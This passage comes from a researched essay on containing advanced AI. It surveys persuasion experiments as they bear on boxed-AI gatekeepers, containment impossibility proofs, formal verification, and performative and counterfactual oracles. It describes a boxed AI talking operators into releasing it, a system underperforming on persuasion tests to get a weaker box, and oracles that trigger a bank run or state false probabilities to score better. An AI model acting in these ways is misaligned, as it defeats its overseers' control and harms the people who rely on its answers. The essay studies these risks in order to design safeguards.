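*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports much larger experiments, in which 76,977 people in the UK talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the AI moved them 9.4 points towards its side compared with a control group. The paper estimates that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. In one of the experiments, between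 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers also found that giving the AI information about the person it was talking to added less than one point to its persuasiveness, which suggests that hiding the operators' personal details from a boxed system would not protect them much. However, persuasiveness rose by only about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model. Changes in later training made a bigger difference. The researchers mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded, but their data cannot show whether such limits would hold against a superintelligent system.

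*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with highly skilled people in experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, did paid research in advance and could win cash prizes. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. When 43 of the debaters returned after about eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, AI was still 4.1 points ahead. Among participants who had opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

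The researchers then restricted the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, to match the debaters' pace. Its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. This is encouraging for box designers, because both limits are easy to impose. But operators would still be talking to a system as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and those debaters moved opinions by nearly ten points.

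*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which a conversation with AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The effects on opinion were concentrated among people who did not already support the cause, and the effects on behaviour among those who did. If gatekeepers respond similarly, the most vulnerable to being persuaded to release a system would be those who already sympathise with it or think it should go free.

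### From political opinions to a trained gatekeeper

Unlike a gatekeeper, most of these participants had no training in resisting persuasion, had not committed themselves to a position in advance and lost nothing by changing their minds. If a gatekeeper's willingness to release a system started at 2 on a 100-point scale, and they would act only at 90, a shift of 26.5 points would bring them only to 28.5. A gatekeeper can also end the conversation and talk to a colleague.

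Other differences make the experiments falsely reassuring. The conversations in the *Science* study lasted nine minutes on average, while a gatekeeper might deal with a system for years. The argument concerns systems far more capable than the ones in these experiments. An average also does not show the few people who change their minds completely, and a system with many gatekeepers may need to persuade only one.

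The experiment most like a gatekeeper's situation gave people a financial reason to resist. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, recruited 1,242 people, some of whom took a quiz and earned money for correct answers. The quiz takers knew their chat partner might not be helpful. When an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a paid human did. Both figures include people who would have got the question wrong anyway. The AI's influence declined during the quiz, while the human persuaders' did not. Liu and colleagues link the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. An operator may be unable to discover this if the questions are too hard for people to check.

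In at least one case, a system has also changed the mind of a person assigned to examine it. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), Google asked the engineer Blake Lemoine in 2022 to investigate whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. During his conversations with it, he became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and later said so publicly. One case can't show how common this is, but a project with many operators has to plan for the most impressionable of them.

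The experiments make it fairly plausible that people would act on bad advice from a capable system, especially if the advice resembled what they already wanted to do. They give much weaker support to the claim that a trained gatekeeper would knowingly release such a system. They also provide little evidence for or against premises 1 and 2, because researchers told the AI what to argue for. A system could be very good at manipulation and have no reason to use it, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how well a model's manipulation works separately from how readily the model manipulates people.

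### Systems of moderate capability

The argument concerns a "sufficiently" capable system but does not specify how capable that is. Below some level of capability, a system could not find an effective message even if one existed, and a reasonable box would contain the system.

Babcock and colleagues therefore say that precautions should depend on developers' estimate of how intelligent a system might be. Above some level, they would not let an untrusted system have conversations with people. At a higher level still, they would treat even its log files and performance figures with great care. They base this partly on the role-plays, which are weak evidence for where to draw either line. This is still a sensible use of the argument, because it helps developers decide when to add precautions rather than dismiss them all as useless.

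It is hard to tell which level a system has reached. A system trying to escape would have reason to do badly on tests of its persuasive ability, and developers who underestimated it would choose too weak a box. The level at which a box fails also depends on its design. A system that could persuade one tired operator to release it might fail to persuade a committee that reads only short written answers.

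The most important practical question is whether a system can be capable enough to do valuable work but not capable enough to defeat its box. This seems likely for some kinds of work. If a system proves theorems in a formal language, a simple program can check every step and will reject an invalid proof, however persuasive the system is. People could then use the system's results without trusting it, even if it were far better at mathematics than they are. But no program can check advice about an epidemic or a war, so people have to judge for themselves whether to believe it.

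## Whether containment is provably impossible

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical proof that containment must fail, whether or not anyone falls for a persuasive message. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the theory of computation to argue that containing a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle. A revised version appeared in a journal in 2021, and the Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, publicised it under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The paper's central theorem is correct, but it supports a much narrower conclusion than either title suggests.

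### The halting problem

The halting problem is to find one method that can always work out correctly, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. If one did, someone could write a contrary program that reads another program's code, uses the method to predict whether that program would halt if given its own code as input, and does the opposite. It runs for ever if the prediction is "halts", and stops if the prediction is "runs for ever". When the contrary program reads its own code, the prediction is wrong either way. Running a program and waiting doesn't solve the problem, because a program that is still going after a year might still stop later.

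### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues define the harming problem as deciding, for any program and any input, whether running that program would harm humans. They show that a solution would also solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a method, called Harm, that always gives the right answer.
2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and, once T has finished, carries out an instruction that harms people.
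3. If T halts, HaltHarm goes on to do harm. If T never halts, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful instruction.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T halts on I.
5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. No method can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example in which opening a safe stands for the forbidden action. A short program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10^18, but the conjecture remains unproven. Every line of the program is easy to understand, yet knowing whether the program is safe requires knowing whether the conjecture is true.

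The theorem shows that no procedure correctly classifies every program as harmful or harmless. A procedure can still classify many programs correctly, and it can avoid mistakes altogether if it sometimes gives no answer.

### From all programs to one AI

The proof does not depend on intelligence. If the last instruction in HaltHarm printed "hello" instead of harming people, the same steps would show that no method can identify every program that prints "hello". If the theorem showed that nobody can control a superintelligent system, it would also show that nobody can control a word processor. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, traces the core of the argument to Henry Gordon Rice, who in 1953 extended Turing's result to other properties of programs.

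People can predict much of the software they use because they deal with particular programs. CSER's example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. *On Controllability of AI* argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, but it acknowledges that the impossibility proof holds only for arbitrary programs and that people can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code.

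Alfonseca and colleagues try to close the gap by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could include any program's input. CSER replies that being able to run every program is different from doing so. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. Developers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

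This is a good reply, but an AI under such a restriction would be less useful than one that can write and run new software, so developers would probably prefer to restrict which programs it runs. CSER also accepts that a complex system may be unpredictable in practice even though no theorem implies this.

The proof also has little to do with boxes in the ordinary sense. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sealed computer with no output doesn't meet this definition because it blocks harmless actions too. The proof even depends on isolation working, since step 2 assumes that T cannot hurt anyone while it runs cut off from the world. The journal version assumes that people can contain a superintelligent AI perfectly, and asks whether they could then verify that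 it was harmless. The theorem therefore concerns when to open a box, and gives no reason to think that a closed one will fail.

Some people object, correctly, that the halting problem doesn't apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but this doesn't help anyone who has to check a program. A program that returns to an earlier state of its memory will repeat itself forever, so in principle an observer could watch until it stopped or repeated. But a program with one kilobyte of memory has about 10^2466 possible states, and Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, a checker that is always right needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the number of states.

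### Checkers that can answer "unknown"

Operators need to reject every harmful program, but they can also reject some harmless ones, as long as they accept enough to get useful work done. A checker can do this by labelling each program "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown" and accepting only those labelled "safe". Linux takes this approach with eBPF, a technology for running small programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A verifier admits a program only if it can prove the program safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones.

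The journal version of the containment paper narrows its claim to "total containment" and adds that, at best, people will have to accept a very small error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This error applies to a checker that must answer yes or no every time. If the checker may also answer "unknown", it can limit its errors to rejecting harmless programs.

Some of those rejections are unavoidable. Pérez-Acle shows this with a program that searches for the checker's own certificate that the program is harmless, and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable checker can never issue that certificate, because issuing it would make the program harmful. So the program searches forever and does no harm, but the checker cannot certify it. The program only needs to be slightly longer than the checker, so lengthening the checker doesn't solve the problem. *Incompleteness of AI Safety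 Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives a related limit from how much information individual cases contain, and that limit would remain even with unlimited computing power.

Hard cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for eight steps caught all the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but missed 30% of the unsafe programs with 24. Running each for 128 steps caught every unsafe program.

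A boxed AI that wanted to get a harmful program past its operators could design the program to wait until the test is over before doing harm. This would get past a checker that accepts any program that behaves well for a while, but not one that demands proof that the program is safe, because making a program harder to analyse only makes rejection more likely.

Operators could instead stop every program after a fixed number of steps. A checker can then always reach the right answer, but in the worst case this takes about as long as running the program. Pérez-Acle points out that operators could use that time to run the program in isolation and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it. In this setting, the mathematics supports boxing the program over trying to predict what it will do.

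Information leaks are harder to check for than forbidden actions. If a program opens the safe, anyone watching eventually sees it. Pérez-Acle also considers a program that publishes a report, which must read the same whichever of two secret memos the program received. Two reports that match so far may differ later. If one is shorter, the program may have stopped or may still be running slowly. No general method can confirm every leak, or clear every program that doesn't leak. This result matters more for boxing than the theorem about harm does, because a box is largely a way of controlling information. A cautious checker can still approve simple programs, such as those that never read the secret.

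### Building programs that people can check

Developers can also design systems to be easier to check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems from parts with a proven property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. The paper recommends starting with the property that the system always halts.

An ordinary neural network already has this property, because it performs a fixed number of operations on each input. If its inputs also have a fixed length, people could in principle test every one. But an input of only 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text, has about 2 × 10^90 possible values.

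Melo and colleagues suggest a less demanding method: run a second program, the judge, on each output, and replace any output that fails its test with a standard harmless reply. This guarantees that no failing output gets out, without requiring a proof about the network. The guarantee can break down when an AI agent runs the network in a loop, because the loop may never end and the judge may have checked each output only on its own. A limit on the total number of steps solves the first problem, but to solve the second, the judge would have to assess the outputs' combined effect. Melo and colleagues say that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

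### What formal verification has achieved

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that it can't be used to contain a superintelligence, because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and a superintelligent machine would take the state of the world as its input.

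Formal verification was also extremely expensive for a long time. Verifying the seL4 kernel's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

AI has since changed this. In October 2026, Anthropic announced machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Its model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

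Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so people don't have to trust the AI that wrote it.

The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. By contrast, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the library proofs show that 239 test programs exit normally, without crashing or making a memory error. These proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes on a modelled computer. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could give the same assurance.

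These results undermine the claim that verification works only for highly restricted programs. The halting problem did not prevent proofs about a large amount of ordinary software, because each proof concerned a particular program. Developers could use the same methods on the code that surrounds a boxed AI, as *Containment Verification* proposes.

### Why a proof about code does not make an answer safe to read

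A proof is only as reliable as the specification and the model of the computer it is based on. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say that proofs have become easier to produce, so the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. AI can help with this too, but less reliably than it can with proofs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translations from ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning. A proof checker would still accept a proof based on a mistranslated specification, which could give developers false confidence.

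Suppose doctors ask a boxed AI how to treat a new infection. A proof could establish that the reply is under 500 characters, that it contains no program code and that the AI has no other output channel. The reply could meet all these conditions and still recommend a drug that damages the liver. To rule that out, the specification would need an accurate account of how the drug affects patients, and people who could write one might not need to ask the AI. Ruling out manipulation would also require an account of how the doctors will respond to what they read. Nobody knows how to write either account for answers in general.

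The theorem about harm avoids this difficulty because its imaginary program contains an explicit instruction that harms people. A sentence of medical advice is not explicitly marked as harmful, so even a method that solved the halting problem would not show the doctors whether to follow the advice.

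## Oracles, and how an answer changes what it describes

A box can limit an oracle to answering questions, but the oracle is useful only if its answers are accurate and people can understand them. Both requirements are hard to state precisely. An oracle that meets them can still change the world through its answers, even if it has no goal of leaving its box.

### What counts as an accurate answer

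Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2012 paper on oracles gives the example of an election forecast that lists the future positions of atoms. The list could be more precise than any political forecast, but nobody could work out from it who would win. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy has no reason to name the winner instead.

Operators could insist on short answers in ordinary language, but the oracle would then have to decide what to leave out. "The Liberals will win" is accurate even if they win by one seat and lose power a week later. Whether the oracle should mention these details depends on why the person asked.

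The paper's other example is a loaded yes-or-no question. Suppose someone asks whether a minister has stopped taking bribes, and the minister never took any. "Yes" and "no" would both suggest past bribery. A third option, "undetermined", doesn't help because it suggests that the facts are unclear. The right response is to reject the question's assumption, which an oracle limited to these answers cannot do.

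A better definition might be that an accurate answer leaves the questioner with true beliefs about what they wanted to know. To meet it, the oracle has to predict how a particular person will interpret each sentence, and it would need the same knowledge to mislead them. The definition would also be hard to train for. If developers asked people to rate answers for clarity, the training would reward answers that seem clear, even if the raters had misunderstood them.

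### Predictions and problems

The 2012 paper divides questions into predictions and problems. A prediction question is about what would happen if people did something, such as "What would happen to traffic if the city charged drivers to enter the centre?" A problem question is about how people can achieve something, such as "How can the city cut traffic by a fifth?"

When people ask an oracle to solve a problem, it chooses the plan. It might suggest cutting traffic by driving shops out of business, because the question didn't mention shops. To rule this out, people would have to list everything they care about, and avoiding that task was one of the main attractions of an oracle. If they instead choose a plan themselves and ask the oracle to predict its consequences, it might still leave out the effect on shops, but they can ask about that separately.

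People can turn a problem into predictions by drawing up ten schemes and asking the oracle how each would turn out. But this gives them only the best of their own ideas, which wastes much of what a superintelligent oracle could offer. Announcing a prediction can also change whether it comes true.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that estimates a loan applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. This prediction is self-fulfilling because it helps to bring about what it predicts. A performative prediction can also undermine itself, as when a forecast of heavy traffic leads drivers to take another road.

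Suppose a concert has a 40% chance of selling out if nobody publishes a forecast. A published forecast attracts attention, so a forecast of p% makes the chance (40 + 0.5p)%. If an oracle forecasts 40%, the chance becomes 60%. If it corrects the forecast to 60%, the chance becomes 70%, and a forecast of 70% makes it 75%. Only a forecast of 80% is still correct after publication, because p = 40 + 0.5p only when p = 80.

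A forecast like this is self-consistent, or a fixed point in mathematical terms. Economists have long asked whether one always exists. As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can negate themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that correct public predictions can exist. A self-consistent forecast exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the probabilities.

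The oracle doubles the concert's chance of selling out by forecasting 80%. It does this without lying or wanting the concert to succeed, and 80% is the only accurate forecast it can give. In other cases, several forecasts would each be accurate if announced, and the oracle's choice among them helps decide what happens.

### Choosing between accurate forecasts

Suppose a weak bank has a 50% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 70%. If the forecast is 70% or higher, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 95%. Two forecasts are self-consistent, 50% and 95%.

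The oracle's developers score it by its squared error, or loss, so lower is better. They record 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, subtract the forecast and square the result. A forecast of 0.5 has a loss of 0.25 either way. A forecast of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025 if the bank fails and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it survives. If the bank fails with probability 0.95 after that forecast, the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475, less than a fifth of the loss from forecasting 0.5. An oracle that minimises its expected loss will therefore cause the bank run, which is worse for everyone who depends on the bank.

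The reason is clearer if we split the expected loss in two, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) do in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If the forecast is f and the true probability is p, the expected loss is (p − f)² + p(1 − p). The first term measures the forecaster's error and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best by stating their true expectation if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In that case, the forecaster can reduce only the first term. The bank's oracle can also reduce the second by making failure nearly certain.

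Other proper scoring rules have a similar bias. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that if several forecasts are self-consistent, any strictly proper rule gives its best score to the lowest or highest of them. In their bank example, the self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so 0.6 can never score best. Under squared error, 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected loss of 0.09, so the score gives the oracle no reason to prefer the outcome in which the bank probably survives.

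This matters only if the oracle takes its own influence into account. A model trained entirely on past records gets no reward for changing events, because its forecasts came too late to affect them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes several ways the behaviour could still arise. For example, a model might compare possible answers and pick the one with the highest expected score. Developers or markets might also keep the models that prove most accurate in use, which favours models that make events more predictable. How likely this is depends on how developers build and select the oracle, so the bank example does not show that every accurate forecaster will steer events.

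### When an inaccurate forecast scores best

The oracle in the bank example tells the truth, but in the concert example squared error rewards an inaccurate forecast. The honest forecast of 80% has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the oracle forecasts 100%, the chance of selling out becomes 90%, and the expected loss is (0.9 − 1)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Exaggerating makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the expected loss by more than the forecast's error raises it.

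*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases like the concert, where the only self-consistent forecast does not score best. They also find that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

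They also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes, using randomly generated responses. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. For comparison, certainty about one outcome is about 1.41 from certainty about another. Errors of that size could affect a decision, but the simulations used simple linear responses, so they don't show how large the errors would be in a real economy.

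If a question has two possible answers and developers know a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the outcome, they can design a scoring rule that keeps the error as small as they like. But the penalties under such a rule are extremely uneven. Suppose each point added to the forecast can move the true probability by at most one point, and developers want an error of no more than about 0.01. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use, accuracy near a probability of two-thirds would matter about 130,000 times as much as accuracy near one-half. They prove that every rule with this guarantee is similarly uneven. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

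Developers can also change how the oracle learns. They can treat each observed outcome as fixed, adjust the forecast to match it, then observe the new outcome and repeat. In the concert example, the forecast moves from 40 to 60, 70 and 75, and approaches 80. The oracle isn't rewarded for moving the outcome, so it has no incentive to exaggerate.

Perdomo and colleagues call the end point of such a process performatively stable, because retraining would not change it. They call a forecast performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss, taking its own influence into account. Stability is the better aim for an oracle because it leads to honest forecasts.

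However, stability does not ensure a good outcome. In the bank example, a process that starts below 70% settles on 50%, and one that starts at 70% or above settles on 95%, so the starting point determines whether there is a bank run. Developers can also accidentally restore the original incentive if they try many training methods and keep the one with the best total score, because this tends to select a method that learns to influence outcomes.

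### Forecasts that depend on what people do

Some questions have no self-consistent answer. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which a large outbreak is certain unless the government imposes social distancing, which always prevents it. The government imposes distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%. A forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast leads to one, so no forecast can be correct.

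Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always achieve a weaker kind of accuracy, in which forecasts match outcomes on average, by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the epidemic example, an oracle could toss a coin to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51%. Outbreaks would follow half of its forecasts, in line with its average forecast of 50%. But every forecast of 49% would lead to an outbreak and every forecast of 51% would prevent one, so the forecasts would be useless as a guide to what happens next. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass demanding statistical tests of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

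The better solution is to ask what would happen under each policy. The answer "there will be a large outbreak without distancing and none with it" is correct whatever the government decides. In general, if a forecast affects events only through people's response to it, a forecast of what would follow each possible response is not performative.

However, this gives the oracle a new way to influence the decision. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which one option has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance. If the oracle reports both chances honestly, people choose the first option and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that the first option has only a 20% chance, people choose the second and the expected squared error falls to 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. People don't discover the lie because they never try the first option.

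Hudson proposes using at least two predictors and scoring each by its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If one predictor steers people towards a more predictable option, all of them become more accurate and none gains an advantage. If one understates the best option's chance of success, another can raise its score by giving the true probability. Hudson proves that people can then reliably identify and choose the option they prefer. The main proof assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities and aims only to maximize its score. A predictor with another goal might accept a worse score to influence the decision.

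Boeken and colleagues offer two other solutions. One is to reward the forecaster for how well things turn out for the person using the forecast, plus a small bonus for accuracy. This requires the person to score how good each outcome would be. The other is to estimate the unpredictability term, p(1 − p), and remove it from the score. In the concert example, the forecast of 100% would then have an expected loss of 0.01 and the honest forecast would have none. But developers can estimate this term only by observing several outcomes under the same conditions, and a particular bank fails only once. Even if they could remove it, both of the bank's self-consistent forecasts would have a loss of zero, so the oracle would have no reason to choose the less harmful one.

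Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, proposes taking this choice away from the oracle by having it report a range. A fixed rule picks the smallest set of probabilities that remains correct however readers narrow it down. In simple cases, the range runs from the event's probability if the oracle gives no answer to the self-consistent forecast that repeated correction would reach. For the concert, the range is 40% to 80%.

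The range may be too wide to be useful. Heitzig's example is a start-up whose self-consistent chances of success are 10%, 80% and 90%. Under a version of the rule that treats all three alike, the oracle reports the whole range from 10% to 90%. The oracle also has to estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives, so nobody can check most of those estimates.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes leaving the choice of forecast to code outside the predictor, which would follow written criteria that people can inspect. One possible criterion is to prefer the forecast that leads to less harm. This would prevent the bank run, but only if someone had specified what counts as harm and the predictor estimated it honestly. A more drastic option is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer.

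### Which questions are safer

Operators can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing their questions carefully. The safest questions are about facts that the answer cannot change, such as the melting point of an alloy.

It also helps if a question is narrow, if people can reverse what they do in response, and if someone can check the answer without trusting the oracle. A narrow question leaves less room for an answer with hidden side effects, and the oracle needs to know less about people to answer it. A city that tries a recommended toll on one road for a month can remove the toll if the prediction turns out wrong, but it can't easily reverse a decision to demolish the road. Checking works best before people act. Operators need to consider all of these properties together, since a request for the design of a dangerous chemical could be narrow and the answer easy to check, but a release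 of the chemical would be impossible to undo.

Mathematics comes closest to meeting every condition. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes computer algebra systems as primitive oracles for mathematics. These programs solve equations and do calculations that a person might do on paper, but they have known design flaws. Theorem provers are more reliable because they check that every step follows from stated axioms, though in 2017 writing proofs for them was very laborious. Sarma and Hay recommend connecting the two so that theorem provers can certify the answers computer algebra systems give.

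AI has since taken over much of the laborious part, as Anthropic's machine-checked proofs about software libraries showed in 2026. An AI could also prove a mathematical conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. As with the library proofs, people can rely on the result without trusting the AI, provided that the Lean statement expresses the conjecture they meant. The AI's answer also doesn't affect whether the conjecture is true, so the AI cannot improve its score by changing the facts.

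Even a mathematical oracle is not completely safe. A correct method for factoring large numbers quickly would break much of the encryption in use today. Sarma and Hay also warn that flaws in such an oracle might do little harm on their own but could become dangerous if a more general AI used them to give people answers that are hard to verify.

Most questions about society are less safe to ask an oracle than a question about a theorem, because the answer can affect the outcome. A forecast that nobody acts on changes very little, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far when it says that performative effects, in which a prediction changes what it describes, occur whenever a model's prediction concerns people. Some Covid-19 forecasters also limited the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, before new policies could have much effect. But people usually ask about recessions,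 epidemics and wars because they intend to act on the answer, and they often cannot undo those actions. Performative effects are also hard to check for, because if an oracle forecasts a recession and one follows, nobody can rerun the year without the forecast to find out whether it helped to cause the recession.

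## Oracles whose answers go unread or come from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two designs that they intended to be safe even with the arbitrarily intelligent oracle of their escape model. The counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for a random few of its forecasts, which are hidden from everyone, to keep it from gaining by changing events. People can read every answer from the low-bandwidth oracle, but it must choose each one from a short list.

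### How the counterfactual oracle works

Operators could settle an oracle's reward at zero and switch it off before anyone read its answer. It would then gain nothing by manipulating its readers, but it would also have no reason to answer well. The counterfactual oracle gets round this by adding a small chance that nobody will read the answer:

1. The operators ask for the value of F, a quantity that somebody can later measure, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle answers with a number, o.
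2. A random draw that the oracle cannot predict decides whether an erasure, E, happens.
3. If E does not happen, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero and shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.
4. If E happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic judge stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore R = I_E S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule.

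Suppose erasures have probability ε. The oracle's reward is zero when there is no erasure, so its expected reward is ε times its expected score in an erasure. Its answer can therefore affect its reward only in an erasure, when nobody reads the answer and it cannot change F. This means that the expected value of F given E, which we call m, is the same whatever the oracle answers.

It remains to show that the best answer is m. Armstrong and O'Rourke build their scoring rules from any smooth, strictly convex function g, meaning one whose curve bends upwards throughout:

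S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o)

Here g′(o) is the slope of the curve at o. In an erasure, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o)g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to the curve at o. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at o, so its height at m is greatest when o = m. The oracle therefore does best by stating m, the expected value of F given that nobody reads its answer. If g(o) = o², the score is F² − (F − o)², which ranks answers as squared error does, because the oracle cannot influence F².

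An output that would persuade people to release the oracle works only if somebody reads it, and by then the oracle's reward is already fixed at zero. If nobody reads it, the judge scores it as a forecast, and it probably scores badly.

The design gives sensible results in some of the earlier examples. If the weak bank has a 50% chance of failing when nobody publishes a forecast, the oracle forecasts 50% and there is no bank run. In the epidemic example, it forecasts that an outbreak is certain, because without a forecast the government would not impose distancing. The government reads this, imposes distancing and prevents the outbreak, so the forecast turns out wrong, but it was the most useful one available. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes more generally that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them stop those predictions from coming true.

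### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, company i made a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of what it would have been unread plus 60% of the forecast. For example, if a company would have made 6 and people read a forecast of 6, it made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

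The network learned only from erasures, so its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on the ones people read. Once the network has learned the undisturbed profits exactly, each published forecast is too low by 30% of its own value. If every company comes up equally often, the mean squared error on read forecasts settles at about 19, so a typical miss is more than 4.

An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would forecast 10.5 for the same company, and publishing that forecast would raise the profit to match, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, as it is designed to, because that is the profit when it has no influence. Publishing its forecast still raises the profit by 1.8, but the oracle isn't rewarded for the rise and didn't choose the forecast to cause it.

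The experiment shows which number the oracle aims for, but it doesn't show whether the design prevents manipulation, because a network that learns 26 numbers has no model of its readers that it could use to manipulate them.

Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since it assumes that nobody reads it and any reader knows this is false. How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to do. In the concert example, the oracle would forecast a 40% chance of selling out, and publishing that forecast would raise the chance to 60%. A promoter can use the 40% figure to decide whether to advertise, but needs the 60% figure to decide how many staff to hire. Readers could correct the forecast if they knew how people would respond to it, but predicting that response is often the hardest part of the problem.

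### What people could ask it

The oracle can be asked only questions whose answers the judge can score without anyone having read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if the operators would test the treatment after an erasure, so they have to commit to the test in advance, even though they usually won't have to carry it out.

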